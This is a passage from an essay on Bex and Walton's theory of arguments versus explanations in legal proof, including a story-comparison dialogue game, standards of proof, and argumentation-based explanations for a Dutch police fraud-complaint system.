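2. Player 2 explains that Haaknat fled after an argument with a man called Benny. Coverage is 0–0, so player 2 must move again and cites Haaknat's own testimony. Player 2 now leads 1–0.
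3. Player 1 argues that suspects are unreliable witnesses, which brings the score back to 0–0. Player 1 then adds that Haaknat is from Suriname, that people from Suriname rob supermarkets, and that his recorded birthplace is Suriname. Player 1 leads 1–0.
4. Player 2 argues that the rule about people from Suriname is based on prejudice. The extended explanation fails, the score is 0–0 again, and player 2 must move.

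The last exchange shows why it is useful to argue about the causal rules in a story. If the players could only compare how much of the evidence each story explained, player 2 could not have raised this objection. But the exchange also exposes a flaw in the scoring, because player 1 gained a point for Haaknat's birthplace, which has nothing to do with whether he robbed anything. A player could also gain a point with a harmless fact, for instance by adding that the supermarket was open that day and producing its opening hours.

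The game is more permissive than the sixteen rules that Bex and Walton wrote later. In the third turn, player 1 explains why Haaknat robbed the supermarket, though player 2 doesn't accept that he did. The later rules would forbid this. An investigator needs such moves because a motive can make a disputed crime more believable.

On the other hand, the game has no challenge move, so a player can't ask for evidence. The protocol's list of permitted moves also omits arguments against an event in the other player's story, though Bex and Prakken mention one as an option for player 1. The boss who doubts that the bridge was open would have to attack the rule that an open bridge makes people late, which he has no reason to doubt, or offer a better explanation of his own.

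### When the best story is still a poor one

The obvious objection to inference to the best explanation is that the best available story may be bad. Rijkbloem's story and the prosecution's could both be false, for instance if the father brought the gun himself and nobody in court has thought of it. Philosophers call this the problem of the bad lot. *There are No Bad Lots* (2024) points out that the best explanation need not be true, and that this is no defect in itself, since only deductive reasoning guarantees true conclusions from true premises. A court can accept some risk of error, but it still has to decide how much.

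Bex and colleagues accept the objection. They write that a story can be the best without being good enough to be held true, and that a theory of proof also needs a standard for a story's "absolute" quality. They add that the law has to set this standard, because no formal model of reasoning can.

A second reason for an absolute standard is that a criminal defendant may decline to tell any story. The prosecution's story would then win by default, however weak. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) gives Prakken and Sartor's account of the burdens involved. The burden of persuasion determines which party must prove a proposition and to what standard, and it stays the same throughout the trial. The burden of production requires enough evidence for the court to consider the case. The tactical burden depends on an advocate's own judgment of the risk of losing the issue.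 The 2008 game models something like the tactical burden, since the losing player has to move, but it treats both players alike and gives neither the burden of persuasion.

In *Burdens and standards of proof for inference to the best explanation* (2010), Bex and Walton added burdens and standards of proof to the hybrid theory. Most earlier models of burdens and standards had used arguments alone. In a longer article, Bex and Walton (2012) applied the resulting model to one civil and two criminal cases. The model evaluates the evidence by comparing the stories on either side, with inference to the best explanation as the central form of argument. They conclude that it has "striking implications" for two traditional standards, preponderance of the evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt.

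Comparing stories suits the civil standard of proof better than the criminal one. The civil standard, preponderance of the evidence, roughly means that a claim is more likely true than not, so a court with two complete stories can reasonably choose the better one. In the amended Rijkbloem comparison, the prosecution's story would meet such a standard by a margin of a single commonsense assumption on each side. That margin is too small for proof beyond reasonable doubt. A conviction would require a story that is good in its own right and much better than the alternatives. The 2010 ordering only ranks the stories, so it doesn't measure how good each one is or how far apart they are.

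Jellema (2021) tries to define the criminal standard of proof while still comparing explanations. A judge might have to choose between two scenarios, that a husband killed his wife and that an unknown madman did, where the first explains the evidence better. For Jellema, whether that justifies a conviction depends on two further conditions. The best explanation on which the defendant is guilty must be substantially more plausible than any explanation on which he is innocent, and there must be no good reason to think that the court has overlooked evidence or an explanation that could realistically clear him.

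The second condition directly answers the bad lot problem. The court only has to ask whether the search for explanations was good enough, not list every possible story. If the police never considered any suspect but the husband, the judge has a reason to doubt the verdict even when the husband's guilt is by far the best explanation available. The first condition is harder to apply because someone has to decide what "substantially more plausible" means.

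Di Bello (2019), in *Plausibility and Reasonable Doubt in the Simonshaven Case*, makes this point against two analyses of a Dutch criminal case, one by Prakken based on arguments and one by van Koppen and Mackor based on scenarios. According to Di Bello, both lack a clear account of plausibility and therefore of reasonable doubt. The hybrid theory does define plausibility, but it does so by counting the assumptions that someone has put forward, so a far-fetched story that nobody has criticized gets the same implausibility score of zero as a sensible one.

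Bex and Walton returned to the subject in *Taking the dialectical stance in reasoning with evidence and proof* (2019), a comment on Allen and Pardo's theory of relative plausibility. On that theory, courts decide cases by comparing the parties' explanations. Bex and Walton hold that their approach is compatible with it and adds arguments to show how evidence supports or attacks an explanation. They prefer both approaches to probabilistic accounts, which they criticize for needing precise numbers and for taking the evidence item by item.

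Bex and Walton are right that a judge can rarely defend a figure for the probability that a witness is lying. But the 2010 ordering also uses numbers, which it gets by counting items of evidence. The count gives a DNA match the same weight as a neighbor's vague memory, whereas a probability can give the match more. Bex and Walton can avoid this by treating the criteria as guidelines, but then the court has to weigh the evidence by judgment, and the theory mainly helps it set out what it is weighing.

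### Does the structure separate them after all?

Bex and Walton claim that the form of a piece of reasoning can't show whether it is an argument or an explanation. But the hybrid theory seems to distinguish the two by form, because its arguments use evidential rules and its stories use causal ones. Two later works also build the difference between causal and evidential reasoning into their formal structure: Bex's *An integrated theory of causal stories and evidential arguments* (2015) and *Deductive and abductive argumentation based on information graphs* (2022), by Wieten, Bex, Prakken and Renooij.

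People can use causal rules in arguments as well as in explanations, so there is no real conflict. Suppose the police have a recording of Rijkbloem shooting Lammers in the head but can't find the body. A prosecutor who says that Lammers is dead because Rijkbloem shot him in the head is using a causal rule to argue that he is dead. Once the police find the body, she can use the same sentence and rule to explain the death.

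The 2010 theory can't represent her first statement as an argument because it allows only evidential rules in arguments. This restriction is specific to that system and doesn't apply to arguments in general. Bex and colleagues themselves note that stories and arguments have a similar structure but differ in how people use them.

The claim about form needs a qualification, because a formal structure can separate arguing from explaining if it also tracks what is already accepted. The hybrid theory records both the inferences and the facts that a justified argument has established, and only those facts can be explananda. With that record, a program could distinguish the prosecutor's argument before the police found the body from the explanation afterwards, which it couldn't do from the inference from the shot to the death alone. Bex and Walton's dialogue rules rely on a similar record, the players'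 commitments.

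## From the dialogue model to explainable AI

The Dutch police use software that reasons with arguments to process complaints about online fraud, and a citizen who gets a result from it may ask why. Bex has worked on this software and on ways to explain its conclusions, which is part of explainable AI, the research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The distinction he and Walton drew between argument and explanation seems to fit the citizen's question, since she may doubt the result or accept it without understanding it. But his later papers seem to use the distinction less than one would expect.

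### What carried over

The clearest link is that Borg and Bex (2024), in the introduction to *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, cite the 2016 article for a "conceptual link" between argumentation and explanation "as different forms of reasoning". This is a loose summary, because Bex and Walton held that the two can share the same reasoning and differ in what the speaker is doing. Borg and Bex then turn to the separate topic of how to explain the conclusions of a system that itself reasons with arguments.

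Borg and Bex take their idea of explanation from the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an explanation points to a cause without which the event being explained would not have happened. They look for the arguments that play this role for a conclusion. To choose a short explanation from many possible ones, they use criteria from Miller's survey of social science research. Their definitions don't mention a listener, commitments or speech acts.

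One assumption does resemble the 2016 rules. Borg and Bex let someone ask why an argument is accepted only if it is in fact accepted. But they require only that the software evaluate the argument as accepted, not that two people agree on it. They also don't credit the 2016 article for the assumption, which is common in work on explanation, so there is little documented influence.

### From a complaint to a conclusion

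Dialogue has a larger place in the police project. In *A.I. for Online Criminal Complaints*, Bex, Peters and Testerink (2016) begin with the mismatch between the reports the police would like and the stories people tell. They wanted software that could hold a natural conversation about a fraud case, because fixed online forms and manual follow-up make the mismatch worse. In *Argumentation-driven information extraction for online crime reports*, Schraagen, Testerink and colleagues (2019) describe the wider collaboration between the National Police and Utrecht University. The complaints concern fake web shops and dishonest second-hand traders.

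Bex (2023) illustrates the system with an invented report. A buyer saw a bicycle on eBay, and the seller said he lived far away and would send it. The buyer paid but received nothing, and then found on Facebook that the seller lived nearby. The software extracts from this text that the buyer paid, the bicycle did not arrive, and the seller gave a false location. It then applies rules with exceptions, based on the criminal code and police policy, to work out whether this is presumably fraud.

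Bex's diagram also has boxes for waiting, a product that the seller never sent, deception, a false website and a delivery failure. Suppose, as these labels suggest, that the rules work like this:

- If the product hasn't arrived and the buyer has waited long enough, the seller presumably didn't send it, unless the delivery failed.
- A false location or a false website indicates deception.
- If the buyer paid, the seller didn't send the product and there was deception, the case is presumably fraud.

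The software should then ask the buyer how long he has waited and whether the delivery service has reported a problem. It needn't ask about a false website, because the false location already indicates deception. Once he answers that he has waited for weeks and that there was no delivery problem, the software can conclude that it was fraud and stop asking questions. If he had written that he never paid, it could have stopped at once, because no further answer could have led it to conclude fraud.

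Bex describes this test, which checks whether new information can still change the conclusion and, if so, which information. He and his colleagues call a conclusion stable when no further information can change it. Twenty open yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, which is presumably why the system uses approximation algorithms instead of trying them all.

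The test saves people from pointless questions, but it covers only information that the rules provide for. If the buyer knows that the seller has cheated three of his neighbors but no rule mentions earlier victims, the software will treat its conclusion as stable without that information.

*A dialogue framework for processing police reports of online trade fraud*, a Utrecht thesis, develops two dialogue systems, each with its own roles and protocol, in which an artificial agent asks supposed victims follow-up questions. The dialogues produce a structured argument that also contains a clear story and an outline of the suspect's way of working. This combination resembles the hybrid theory. However, the agent's questions collect facts and are not challenges or explanation requests in Bex and Walton's sense.

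### Which arguments explain a conclusion

Borg and Bex introduced their method for explaining such conclusions in *A Basic Framework for Explanations in Argumentation* (2021), with funding from the Ministry of Justice and the police, and extended it in 2024. They start from an argumentation framework, AF = ⟨Args, Att⟩, where Args is a set of arguments and Att is the attack relation between them. A preferred extension is an admissible set, in the same sense as in Castagna and colleagues' protocol, that isn't contained in any larger admissible set.

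A framework can have several preferred extensions, which represent different defensible views of the case. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one of them and skeptically accepted if it belongs to all.

One could answer "why is A accepted?" by listing an extension that contains A. But an extension may include arguments that have nothing to do with A. Borg and Bex therefore select the relevant arguments with two functions, where X is an extension:

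- **Defending(A, X)** is the set of arguments in X that defend A. An argument defends A directly if it attacks one of A's attackers, and indirectly if it defends one of A's defenders.
- **NoDefAgainst(A, X)** is the set of arguments that attack A, directly or indirectly, and that X does not attack.

If A belongs to X, the first set explains why A is accepted there. If it doesn't, the second set explains why not.

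The 2024 article uses a graph with six arguments as its running example. Borg and Bex give the arguments only letters and logical symbols, so this table uses invented contents to make the example easier to follow.

| Argument | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | The parcel never arrived, so the seller didn't send it. | none |
| B | The parcel's route ran through a depot that flooded, so its absence doesn't show that the seller didn't send it. | A |
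| C | The depot didn't flood. | B, D |
| D | The depot flooded. | C |
| E | The route didn't run through the depot. | B, F |
| F | The route ran through the depot. | E |

B depends on both D and F, so an argument against either of them also attacks B. The graph has four preferred extensions.

| Preferred extension | Is A accepted? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C, E} | yes | C and E defend A |
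| {A, C, F} | yes | C defends A |
| {A, D, E} | yes | E defends A |
| {B, D, F} | no | no defence against B, D and F |

A is credulously but not skeptically accepted. In the second row, F belongs to the extension, but the selection leaves it out of the explanation because the route through the depot does not contribute to A's acceptance.

The 2024 version also makes the chosen extension explicit. The 2021 version took the explanation for a credulous reasoner from an arbitrary extension, so a user could not specify which view of the case the software should explain.

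### Shorter and more pointed answers

In the first row of the table, C and E both defend A, although one would be enough. Borg and Bex call a set of arguments sufficient for accepting A if it is relevant to A, has no internal conflict, and defends both itself and A against every attacker. An argument is necessary for A if it is relevant to A and no admissible set contains A without it. So {C} and {E} are each sufficient for A, but neither argument is necessary. For B, the set {D, F} is sufficient and both members are necessary, since the excuse fails unless the depot flooded and the parcel was due to pass through it.

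Another advantage of looking inside the arguments is that a premise can be necessary even when no whole argument is. Suppose that C and E both rest on the courier's logbook. The buyer can do without either argument but not without the logbook, so the most useful short explanation would mention the logbook.

"Shortest" can mean either that dropping members can't produce a smaller explanation or that no other explanation has fewer members. *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation* (Borg and Bex, 2020) uses a graph with seven arguments in which {C} and {E, G} both explain why A is accepted. Neither set contains the other, so both are minimal in the first sense, but only {C} has the fewest members.

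People who ask "why P?" often mean "why P rather than Q?" Borg and Bex (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions*, call P the fact and Q the foil. They answer the question with the arguments that appear in both the explanation of why the fact is accepted and the explanation of why the foil isn't.

They illustrate this with software that helps the police identify fraudulent web shops. Someone has complained about a shop with a suspicious web address. The shop could be cleared if the complaint had been withdrawn or if the address were on the chamber of commerce's register. Neither exception helps in this case, because the police already know the owner and the registration has recently lapsed. The full explanation of why the shop counts as fraudulent includes both points. If an analyst asks only why the shop's registration doesn't clear it, the exception for registered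 addresses becomes the foil, and their method leaves out the point about the owner.

Someone who asks why often leaves the foil unstated. Formal argumentation has an advantage here over many other AI methods, because the attacks in the graph show which arguments conflict with the conclusion and could serve as foils. Borg and Bex (2022) later formalized further types of contrast from the literature on human explanation.

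### A complainant asks "why?"

Suppose the software tells a buyer that his case is presumably not fraud because the delivery failed, and he asks why. Borg and Bex do not apply the 2016 distinction to such a case, so the analysis below goes beyond their papers.

The buyer could be asking about the software or about the case. He can read on the screen that the software reached this conclusion, so nobody disputes that it did. A list of the arguments behind the conclusion helps him understand how the software reached it, so the list is an explanation by Bex and Walton's definition.

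Whether the seller committed fraud is a separate question. If the buyer doubts the result, the police should give him an argument, so the same list now has to be convincing. If he accepts that the delivery failed but can't see how that happened, he wants an explanation of the event, which the list may not contain. A message from the courier that the parcel is missing is good evidence of a failed delivery, but it doesn't explain what went wrong.

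A buyer with doubts needs more than the arguments that defend a conclusion, because these answer objections but leave out the original reason for the conclusion. Borg and Bex prove that this kind of explanation is empty when nothing attacks the argument in question. They add "existence explanations", which list the arguments for a conclusion, or just their premises or rules. Together, the two kinds give the buyer both reasons and replies to objections.

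He might still reject a premise or a rule. Many of the premises come from his own report, so he is already committed to them unless the software misread his text. The rules come from the police, and he has never accepted them. Under Bex and Walton's protocol, he could challenge a claim about the rules. Borg and Bex's explanations can list the rules the software used, but they include no reasons for a rule unless someone has entered those reasons as arguments.

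Secrecy may be another obstacle. Borg and Bex changed the rules in their web shop example partly because the actual system "cannot be published". If the complaint system can't be published either, the buyer can't see the rule that decided his case, so he can't challenge it.

The software would also have to find out what kind of answer he wants. It has a record of the facts he reported but not of whether he accepts the conclusion. The simplest remedy is to ask him, as Bex and Walton suggest for Beth.

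### Justifications for opaque models

In the complaint system, the arguments in an explanation are the ones the software used. Many other AI models don't reason with arguments. For these, Peters, Bex and Prakken (2023) use the word "justifications" instead of "explanations" in the title of their paper, *Model-and data-agnostic justifications with a fortiori case-based argumentation*.

In an a fortiori argument from past cases, a new case should have the same outcome as an earlier one if the grounds for that outcome are even stronger. For example, if a shop with one suspicious feature turned out to be fraudulent, a shop with that feature and two other suspicious ones presumably is too. This argument is model-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on how a model works inside. It can therefore support the model's output, but it can't show how the model arrived at it.

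Under the 2016 distinction, this is an argument for the output, so "justification" is a better name for it than "explanation". It could convince someone who doubts that the shop is fraudulent, but it would reveal little about why the model flagged the shop, and it might mislead anyone who took the earlier case for the model's actual reason.

### Trust and critical questions

Bex also helped supervise an experiment by Esther Nieuwenhuizen on citizens' trust in the complaint system. She compared different types of explanation and found that a justification of the specific decision substantially increased trust, according to ALGOPOL (2021), a research project on algorithms in policing.

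*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports two representative survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use. The first, with 717 participants, tested an explanation of the procedure, an explanation of the rationale, and both together. Each increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested "directive" explanations, which tell people what to do to get the outcome they want. Overall, the paper concludes that explanations in any form strengthen trust.

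This is encouraging for the police, but it doesn't show that people trusted the system for good reasons. Explaining the general procedure also increased trust, even though such an explanation gives no reason to think that the result in a particular case is right. An explanation does harm if it makes people follow a wrong recommendation. A better test would include some wrong recommendations and measure whether explanations help people to reject them. Scheffers, Bex and Borg (2024) have since studied the formal work with human participants in *Related Explanations in Formal Argumentation, an Empirical Study*.

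Walton's work offers a way to make trust depend more on reasons. McBurney and Parsons ask how the recipient of an explanation could assess it, leaving aside how to generate one. They suggest using Walton's argument schemes, common patterns of reasoning that come with critical questions. In the scheme for expert opinion, a claim is plausibly true because an expert in its field asserts it. Walton's six questions are how knowledgeable the source is, whether this is the right field, what exactly the source asserted, whether the source is reliable, whether other experts agree and whether there is evidence. McBurney and Parsons add a seventh, whether the source stands to gain.

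They apply the scheme twice in an example where an epidemiologist says that no more than six people should meet indoors. When someone asks for his evidence, he points to a computer model. They then treat the model as an expert too and ask whether it is reliable, which is a question for professional programmers. The buyer could question the complaint system in the same way, asking whether the police have tested it against cases that investigators later solved, and whether the police benefit when it discourages people from filing reports. An explanation drawn only from the arguments inside the software would not answer either question.

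McBurney and Parsons also want the recipient to ask these questions in a dialogue, but they hesitate between a persuasion dialogue, in which the explainer tries to get the explanation accepted, and one in which the recipient just seeks information. Beth's "why?" is ambiguous in much the same way.

The question has some practical importance under European law. The General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain automated decisions and entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read this as an implicit right to explanation. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act explicitly grants a right to clear and meaningful explanations of some decisions that involve high-risk systems. But someone who contests a decision doubts that it is right, so in Bex and Walton's terms she needs an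 argument she can challenge, even though the law uses the word "explanation".

Prajescu and Confalonieri conclude that computational argumentation is "best positioned" to meet both the technical and the legal demands. It suits contested decisions because it represents objections and replies directly. But their claim still goes beyond the evidence, since they list tests in judicial settings among the open challenges.
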